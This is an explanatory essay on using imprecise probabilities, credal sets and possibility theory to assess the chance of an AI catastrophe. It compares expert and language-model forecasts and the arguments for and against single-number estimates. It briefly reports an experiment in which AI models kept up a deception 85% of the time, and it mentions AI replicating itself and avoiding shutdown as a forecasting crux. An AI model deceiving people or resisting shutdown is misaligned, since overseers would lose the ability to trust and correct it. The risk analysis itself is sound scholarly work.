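# Possibility theory and imprecise probabilities for assessing unprecedented AI catastrophes

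## What makes an unprecedented event hard to put a number on

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical methods that describe uncertainty with bounds or sets of probabilities instead of a single number. Possibility theory, a related approach, grades how compatible an event is with what people know. The mathematician George Boole worked on bounds for probabilities in the 1850s, and the statistician Peter Walley named imprecise probability in a 1991 book. Engineers and climate scientists have since used such methods where data were scarce.

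No artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear, so estimates of the chance of one rest on judgements, which differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) compares a sceptical and a concerned group of forecasters, whose estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.001 and 0.25, a factor of 250 apart. Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) uses to mean a best guess at the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. According to the same article, no scientific method can determine the odds. Whether forecasters can still say anything useful depends on what kind of uncertainty they face.

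### A die with three unseen faces

An outcome is one complete way that things could turn out, and an event is any set of outcomes. When a die is rolled, each face is an outcome, and "an even number" is an event that contains three outcomes. A probability assigns every event a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers for an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Anyone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1 therefore also gives its absence 0.9, even without evidence for that absence.

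A probability can be interpreted as a frequency or as a degree of belief, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. A frequency is the share of many repeated trials in which an event occurs. Frequencies can't help with human extinction because, as Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, it has never happened. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects an event. The person starts with an initial figure, the prior, and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. This approach can still be used for extinction, but Beard and colleagues note that when evidence is sparse, the choice of prior matters far more than it does in ordinary science.

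Lohn uses a six-sided die to show what a single degree of belief leaves out. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. The next roll is uncertain in two ways. There is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness, because nobody can tell which face will come up. There is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, because you don't know what is on the unseen faces. Turning the die over to look at them would remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

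How much of the die is certain to favour a star? One face in six, so 1/6. How much of it could favour a star? Every face except the two blanks, so 4/6. Both answers follow from what you have seen. A single probability for the star needs something more, namely an assumption about the hidden faces. If each of them carries a star with probability *q*, then

P(star) = (1 + 3*q*) / 6.

Lohn extrapolates from the visible faces, a third of which have stars, so *q* is 1/3 and the answer is also 1/3. Someone who thinks a hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank sets *q* to 1/2 and gets 5/12, or about 0.42. Setting *q* to 0 or 1 gives the two ends of the range, 1/6 and 4/6. The three visible faces don't determine which value of *q* is right.

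A second die has all six faces visible, with stars on two of them, so its probability of a star is also 1/3. A gambler who must bet on one roll may treat the two dice alike, but a person who can investigate before betting should not. If one more face of the half-seen die turns out to have a star, then half its visible faces have stars and the extrapolated probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The second die has no hidden faces, so further inspection cannot change its probability.

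Real risks mix chance and ignorance, and Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in the case of AI. In one of the brief's examples, AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time in an experiment, and researchers can refine that frequency with more trials. But they don't yet know when a model would start to deceive outside the laboratory, or how society would respond.

### Dividing ignorance equally

The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works for a die because a cube is symmetrical, but the possible outcomes of AI have no such symmetry, so the result depends on how the assessor divides them. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 1/2. Splitting the second into "advanced AI arrives and stays under control" and "advanced AI never arrives" lowers the probability of catastrophe to 1/3. Splitting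 catastrophe instead, into deliberate misuse and loss of control, raises it to 2/3. An assessor could get 1% by listing one catastrophic outcome and 99 harmless ones.

These figures differ only because the list of outcomes changed, since nobody learned anything new about AI between them. A list of non-overlapping outcomes that covers every case is called a partition, and this dependence on the list is called the partition problem. It also appears in the default values on forecasting sites. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a user-submitted forecasting question with a ten-year horizon, and its review page shows initial probabilities of 50% for yes and 50% for no. These are starting values on a form and probably not anyone's forecast, but if the question had listed ten possible answers, the same equal split would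 have given each one 10%.

A defender of single probabilities can reply that a sensible assessor does not use the principle of indifference, but picks a prior that reflects everything they know. That is a fair reply and it removes the absurdity, but the person who receives the figure still cannot tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from the choice of prior. Another reply is to put a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, such as *q* in the case of the die. Lohn objects that the shape of such a distribution is rarely justified. Also, only the average of the distribution matters for a single roll. If *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2, which gives 5/12 again.

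An assessor with no evidence can instead give catastrophe a lower probability bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, which stay the same however finely anyone divides the list of outcomes. This assessment is called vacuous, and an assessor can use it to admit ignorance. It is useless for making decisions on its own, so bounds are mainly of interest when some evidence narrows the gap between them.

### Asteroids and loss of control

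An event can be unprecedented and still have a good probability estimate. No one has witnessed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten human extinction, though Earth certainly had very large impacts in the distant past. Rowe and Beard nevertheless quote an annual probability of 1 in 10 million for an extinction-level strike.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes how scientists estimate the frequency of catastrophic asteroid impacts. They use thousands of observed small impacts to model how frequency falls as energy rises, then extend the curve to energies that no one has observed. They separately use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate the energy at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The curve then gives the estimated frequency of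 impacts at that energy.

Beard and colleagues list studies that apply the same method to solar flares, influenza pandemics and biological attacks, extending curves from small events to large ones. The estimates then depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Rowe and Beard mention a subtler bias. A catastrophe that leaves no observers goes unrecorded, so the historical record understates how often such catastrophes happen. Still, anyone who doubts the asteroid figure knows what further measurements to make.

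Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is difficult from the first step, which is choosing past cases to compare it with. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to an event that their frequency can serve as an estimate of its probability. A car insurer uses past accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, as a rough illustration, that choosing different drivers might shift the estimate by 20%. They hold that no reference class exists for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but in their view none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

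Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, still used reference classes. Different ways of choosing and combining them gave priors for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of nearly 1,700 times. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than it sounds, because they concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and such a wide range is what one would expect from many loosely fitting classes and no good one. The range does provide a rough bound, since its top is well below 1 and its bottom is above 0, but it covers only the classes that one researcher thought to include.

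Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. The deeper difference from asteroids is that informed people disagree about whether and how this would happen. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, gives a reason why data may not end the disagreement. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation was on one theory than on the other. A person who expects doom from some future system and a person who expects none would give about the same probability to another year of AI development without disaster, so the ratio is near 1 and both keep roughly the odds they started with. Some observations even widen the disagreement. When a new model finds many security flaws in software,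 one camp sees capabilities outrunning control, and the other sees a warning that will bring regulation in time.

Years without a catastrophe can be evidence about the risk, contrary to the essay's claim that even a thousand of them would change nothing. Suppose a pessimist puts the danger at 2% a year, starting now, and an optimist puts it at 0.01%. Fifty quiet years have a probability of 0.36 on the pessimist's theory and 0.995 on the optimist's, so they shift the odds towards the optimist by a factor of about 2.7. The essay's claim holds only if the pessimist thinks all the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet. Many pessimists do think this, so the argument has force today, but it depends on their particular theories and may not always hold. The essay itself proposes a solution, which is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable precursor of disaster and on which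 way it should move their estimates.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the event. Some of the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording and adapts it for an audience at Harvard. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models. The word "permanent" makes forecasting awkward because no finite period of observation could confirm that disempowerment was permanent, since recovery might always come later.

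The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, uses a death toll instead. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than one in ten of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. An event can meet this definition without meeting the researchers', and vice versa. A slow transfer of power to machines that killed no one would count only as disempowerment, while a war that killed a billion people and ended in recovery would meet the 10% threshold without being permanent.

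Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, and defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They acknowledge that these harms may not be equally severe, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

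Sources differ on how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues apply the term to a loss of a little over $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same loss in a lesser category, an AI harm event, along with any incident that kills at least 50 people. Its median expert gave such an event a 62% probability by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year as 2%. The panel, technology and date are the same, so the 31-fold gap is due entirely to the difference between the events. Any comparison of two people's p(doom) therefore has to start by checking that they are estimating the same event.

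### Four ways to write it down

Once the definition of AI catastrophe and the date are fixed, an assessor might give a weight of 0.02 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.58 to the evidence against it. The remaining 0.40 is uncommitted, because the assessor knows nothing that would place it on either side. These weights are invented for easy arithmetic. They have the same form as Lohn's summary of the die, which puts 1/6 on a star, 2/6 on no star and 3/6 on ignorance.

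To get a single probability from these weights, the assessor has to choose how to treat the 0.40, and the same evidence gives different answers depending on that choice. Leaving it out and rescaling the rest, as Lohn does when converting weights to a probability, gives 0.02/0.60, or about 0.03. Sharing it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 0.22. Splitting "no catastrophe" into two outcomes and sharing the 0.40 equally among all three gives about 0.15.

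To give a single-number probability, the assessor picks one of these figures and assigns the remaining probability to "no catastrophe". The result is compact and easy to use in calculations, but it doesn't show how the assessor chose the figure.

A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. If the uncommitted 0.40 could belong entirely to catastrophe or entirely to no catastrophe, the assessor's credal set includes every probability of catastrophe from 0.02 (the lower probability) to 0.42 (the upper probability).

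The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions, which keep the weights themselves in a mass function. Belief in catastrophe is the total weight that implies it (0.02 here), and its plausibility is the total weight that does not contradict it (0.42 here).

In Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's formulation, a possibility distribution grades each outcome from 0 to 1 by how compatible it is with what is known, and at least one outcome must get a 1. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so a catastrophe can have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

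## Single-number probabilities of AI catastrophe

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are single-number probabilities. In 2026, expert panels, language models and individual researchers produced these estimates using quite different methods.

### How the current figures are made

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers monthly surveys over three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the public.

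The panel's 2% for 2050 comes from the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

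Small differences in wording can change what a panel's answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it described one question. The question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict on AI progress, which is different from asking how likely each kind of progress is.

The institute's other series, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), uses language models as forecasters. In September 2026 it used two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The published figure is the unweighted median of the four. On 10 September, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 6%,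 and individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' estimates are close to those the experts give assuming rapid progress. Part of the gap between models and experts may therefore come from different expectations about the speed of progress, rather than about how dangerous a given system would be. The Forecasting Research Institute defends the use of models on the grounds that one matched superforecasters on its forecasting test in July 2026. But such a test can only score questions that already have answers. The models can also find published human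 estimates on the web, so their agreement with people would not be independent confirmation.

Saeri and colleagues questioned their 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk within their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new safeguards, they assigned "catastrophic" an average of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to 12%.

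These figures are far above LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, partly because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower and partly because the Delphi study reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how much the mean might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far apart the experts are or whether they are right.

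A policymaker may still treat such a figure as a measurement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable and require action. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached that level without new safeguards. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

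Individuals usually give no method for their estimates. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026 set off a public argument about such numbers, and Axios collected estimates at the time. The highest was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and called anyone's figure "a wild guess".

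### Eight weeks of argument

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that discussion only slightly narrowed the gap between sceptics and concerned experts. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn compares the two starting figures, 0.001 and 0.25, and converts them into belief functions.

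The organisers, who published a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, considered several explanations for this. Lack of effort was unlikely, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI would arrive was not the explanation either, because both sides put the chance of that by 2100 at around 90%.

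Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

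They disagreed more about the longer term. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But their probabilities of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40% and 30%. The groups disagreed because sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more.

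This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers scholarly collaborations in general, found that about 34% of participants reported a change in someone's beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

If a government wanted one figure from the 2023 exercise, it would have to choose how to combine 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any scale, is about 1.5%. Neither figure matches either group's typical view, and the participants learned nothing about AI that would justify choosing one average over the other.

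### Bets and consistency

The main theoretical case for single numbers began with Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, who derived the rules of probability from betting. Suppose someone considers 2 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, and 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. That person would sell the pair for 92 cents and then owe the buyer $1, losing 8 cents whatever happens. If the two prices added up to more than $1, the person would buy the pair and also be certain to lose money.

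A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. To avoid one here, the prices must sum to exactly $1. Similar sets of bets can be used to derive the other rules of probability.

This argument relies on the person having a single price for both buying and selling. Someone who buys the catastrophe ticket only at 2 cents or less, and sells it only at 42 cents or more, can also avoid a sure loss, and credal sets use such separate prices. Another problem is that nobody can collect on a bet on human extinction. Defenders answer that the bets are imaginary and serve to expose inconsistent valuations. This seems right, but the argument only makes a person's numbers consistent with one another. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 25% are both consistent if they give 99.9% and 75% to no catastrophe.

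In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox reached the same rules without mentioning money. He assumed that the plausibility of a statement is a real number, and that the plausibility of its denial depends only on that number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" is some function *F* of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Three statements can be grouped in two ways, as "(A and B) and C" or "A and (B and C)", and both should give the same answer:

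*F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) = *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)).

If *F* is smooth enough, this equation implies that *F* is multiplication on a suitable scale, so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The assumption about denials then implies that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample with finitely many statements, so the theorem must also assume that there are enough different plausibility values. For unprecedented events, the opening assumption is a more serious problem, because anyone who thinks a state of knowledge takes two numbers to describe rejects it.

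### Scoring forecasts

A third argument concerns accuracy. The Brier score penalises a forecast *p* by (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and by *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster whose real probability is *q* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A rule under which honesty is the only best policy is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, is strictly proper too.

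The Brier score also penalizes inconsistency. The person from earlier, who gave 0.02 for catastrophe and 0.90 for no catastrophe, receives a total penalty over both forecasts of 1.7704 if the catastrophe happens and 0.0104 if it doesn't. Raising each forecast by 0.04, so that they sum to 1, lowers the penalties to 1.7672 and 0.0072. De Finetti proved that for every inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set has a lower penalty whatever happens.

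Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to coarse categories, of the kind that intelligence analysts express in words such as "likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short horizons or a particular scoring rule. The finer distinctions in the forecasts therefore carried information. However, the tournament's questions were eventually resolved, so forecasters could learn from the answers. The study is evidence against vague forecasts where such feedback exists, but weaker evidence about unprecedented catastrophes, for which no forecasts have been scored.

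Interval forecasts are harder to score than single-number forecasts. Take the range from 0.02 to 0.42, and suppose it is scored by averaging the Brier penalties at its two ends. The penalty is 0.6484 if the catastrophe happens and 0.0884 if it doesn't. A single forecast at the midpoint, 0.22, gets lower penalties in both cases, 0.6084 and 0.0484, so a forecaster who wants a good score will report the midpoint instead of the interval.

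A more lenient rule could score the interval by whichever end is closer to the outcome, which reduces the penalties to 0.3364 and 0.0004. But a forecaster who believes 0.22 would then expect a penalty of 0.07 for reporting the interval and 0.17 for reporting 0.22. Reporting the vacuous range from 0 to 1 would be better still, since its penalty is always zero.

No adjustment of the penalties avoids both problems. For any pair of penalties a rule assigns to an interval, either some single number does at least as well whether or not the catastrophe happens, or some forecaster with a precise belief would gain by reporting the interval. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) proves that no real-valued score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) concludes that a person who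 cares only about accuracy cannot be required to hold imprecise beliefs.

Defenders of intervals have several replies, each of which gives up something different. Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves constructed a strictly proper rule that compares forecasts on one quantity and uses another to break ties, so the score is no longer a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, keep the single number but weaken the requirement that honesty be strictly better than every alternative. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet make honest reporting the best policy again by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster which methods might be used to turn an interval into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst, and then choose one at random.

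These replies show that intervals can be scored, though less simply than point estimates. The impossibility result is a practical drawback for anyone running a forecasting tournament, but it is a poor reason to think that someone's evidence about AI supports a precise number, because making forecasts easier to score doesn't add any evidence.

### Can anyone justify the number?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers how a government can explain costly restrictions to people who doubt the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. One is an inductive estimate from past cases, which they reject for AI because there is no suitable reference class.

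A deductive estimate follows from a trusted model of how something works. People have tried to make one for AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, then estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than anything in asteroid science. Even if both were right, they would help predict only when such AI arrives, not whether people would lose control of it.

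That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, and their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

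Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of F outscoring G on the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, it would still take about a hundred million. The accuracy that Friedman and colleagues measured is therefore almost no evidence of whether the same forecasters exaggerate tiny risks.

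The logarithmic score treats errors in the other direction very differently. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range. That may be true of someone with only a range in mind, but a forecaster who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million should report the average, just over 0.5%, under any strictly proper scoring rule. The higher figure largely determines such an average, even when the forecaster is neither biased nor gaming the score.

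Their argument is strong against a government that quotes 10% as if it were a finding. They are less clear about what a government should do instead, since ignoring the risk also relies on a judgement about its size. Harford suggests that a number may be the wrong thing to ask for. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form computers would take, and so was unprepared for laptops and game consoles.

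### When the evidence fits both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise human forecasters, but *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no well-founded probability to give. The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same value from the same evidence. As long as the evidence barely favours one rival theory over another, so that the likelihood ratio stays near 1, the final probability mostly reflects the prior.

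A Bayesian might answer that we can average over all the theories instead of choosing one, and that moderate theories should keep the result stable. The essay argues that the weights in this average also depend on the framework. In the theory it uses, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior weight, and a hypothesis that is short in one conceptual language may be long in another.

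Suppose one group of theories gives doom a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. In a framework that describes the first group in 5 fewer bits than the second, the prior odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the first group, and the average probability of doom is about 0.48. In a framework that describes the second group in 5 fewer bits, the average is about 0.016. The first average is about 30 times the second, even though both use the same theories and the same evidence.

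This effect occurs only if the frameworks reverse which theories count as simple. The essay illustrates the idea with two well-known writers on AI but doesn't measure the length of their theories in any formal language, so the size of the effect for actual disagreements is unknown. One could also average over the frameworks, but that requires another prior.

A more intuitive objection is that an event can be unprecedented without its probability being unknowable. If the inhabitants of a planet that had never suffered an impact saw a moon-sized rock heading straight for them, and they knew physics and geology, it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. Perhaps people can likewise learn enough about algorithms, economics and politics to work out the danger from AI.

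The essay agrees about the asteroid. The impact would be unprecedented, but its mechanism is familiar, and every observation of a moving body helps to test it. The mechanism of an AI catastrophe is in dispute, and more facts about algorithms or politics don't help settle the dispute if each camp's theory can accommodate them all.

This is a good answer to the asteroid example, and it turns the argument into an empirical one about how well current evidence separates the theories. The 2023 collaboration provides a rough measurement of this. Its participants found questions that would shift their views, which would be impossible if the evidence were completely uninformative. But one of the best questions was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap by 2030, so evidence seems able to bring the camps together, but very slowly.

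### A distribution over the probability

Bayesians can treat the probability of catastrophe like the unknown *q* of the half-seen die and put a distribution over it. An assessor who can't decide between the sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25 might give each a weight of one half. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1255.

In general, if *f*(*p*) describes how much weight the assessor gives to each possible value *p*, then

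P(catastrophe) = ∫ *p* *f*(*p*) d*p*,

which is the mean of *f*. The spread has dropped out. It drops out of decisions too. If a policy is worth *a* when the catastrophe happens and *b* when it doesn't, its expected value for a given *p* is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Averaging this over *f* gives *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*, where *m* is the mean. An assessor torn between 0.001 and 0.25 will therefore rank policies exactly like one who is sure of 0.1255, as long as neither can learn anything before acting.

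The spread does matter when there is time to learn. Suppose the annual risk is either 2% or 0.01%, and both are equally likely. Someone unsure which is true puts the first-year risk at about 1%, as does someone certain that the risk is 1.005% every year. Over fifty years, the certain person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.40 and the unsure person puts it at 0.32, because each year without one makes the lower rate more credible. The spread also shows how much research might be worth, since finding out which rate is true could change the best policy.

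But this assessor still gives one number for each question, such as 1% for the first year or 32% for fifty years. Publishing the whole distribution shows readers how unsure the assessor is, but the spread can directly affect a one-off choice only if the assessor stops averaging and keeps the different probabilities separate.

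## Credal sets: bounds from many probability distributions

An assessor who cannot decide between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25 can keep both, along with everything in between, instead of averaging them. The result is a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members have all seen the same evidence but disagree, each holding a reasonable and precise set of probabilities.

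If *K* is the credal set, the lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest that any member gives it:

*L*(*A*) = min *p*(*A*) and *U*(*A*) = max *p*(*A*), over all *p* in *K*.

In each distribution in the set, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, so the distribution with the lowest probability of catastrophe has the highest probability of no catastrophe. Therefore *U*(*A*) = 1 − *L*(not *A*), and bounds of 0.001 and 0.25 for catastrophe imply bounds of 0.75 and 0.999 for no catastrophe.

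A credal set contains information that is lost in calculations that use only its bounds. If nobody knows how a coin is weighted, heads and tails both have bounds of 0 and 1. Someone who saw only those bounds might think that both sides could have a probability of 0.9, but the two probabilities add up to 1 in every distribution in the set. Every distribution also makes one head in one toss at least as likely as two heads in two tosses, which the bounds don't show because they are 0 and 1 for both events.

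### Levi's committee and Walley's prices

The philosopher Isaac Levi began defending credal sets in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his argument that a person with a perfectly clear mind may still judge any exact figure "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. This differs from a view often attributed to the statistician I. J. Good, that people have precise probabilities in their heads but cannot see them clearly. On that view, a forecaster could narrow the bounds by thinking harder about their own opinion, whereas on Levi's view only more evidence can narrow them.

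Levi also required the set to be convex, which means that if two distributions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. He required this because each average is a possible way to settle the disagreement between them. However, averaging can make two events dependent even when both original distributions treat them as independent. Suppose two advisers agree that events *X* and *Y* are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both events occur are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. The average probability of each single event is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Adding averages to a set never changes the bounds on a single event, but it can matter when a model has several steps.

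Peter Walley instead interpreted the bounds as prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy it, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. In 1961, the statistician C. A. B. Smith had questioned de Finetti's assumption of a single price for both buying and selling, and Walley built his theory on Smith's idea.

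The gap between the prices lets us distinguish indecision from indifference. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, compare a coin that you know is fair with one that might be loaded or have two heads. One gamble wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and the other does the reverse. You are indifferent between them with the fair coin, because they are equally good, but with the unknown coin you just have no reason to prefer either. Someone who must use a single probability and treats heads and tails alike has to assign 1/2 for both coins and act as if indifferent.

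Adding a cent to the first gamble shows the difference between indifference and indecision. An indifferent person now prefers that gamble, but an undecided person may still have no preference, because the extra cent is trivial next to the possibility that the coin has two tails.

Levi and Walley started from different ideas, but their mathematics agrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, a person's buying prices are consistent in Walley's sense exactly when they are the lowest expected values given by some set of probability distributions.

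### Repairing inconsistent bounds

Walley's theory has two tests of consistency. Suppose an assessor classifies every AI catastrophe as either deliberate misuse or loss of control, but not both. The assessor's probability bounds, invented for this example, are 0.01 to 0.05 for misuse and 0.02 to 0.10 for loss of control.

If the assessor also gives catastrophe of either kind a lower probability of 0.20, they will pay 20 cents for a ticket on "either". They will also sell a ticket on misuse for 5 cents and a ticket on loss of control for 10. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the assessor loses 5 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and bounds avoid sure loss if they allow none. These bounds allow one, and no probability distribution satisfies all of them.

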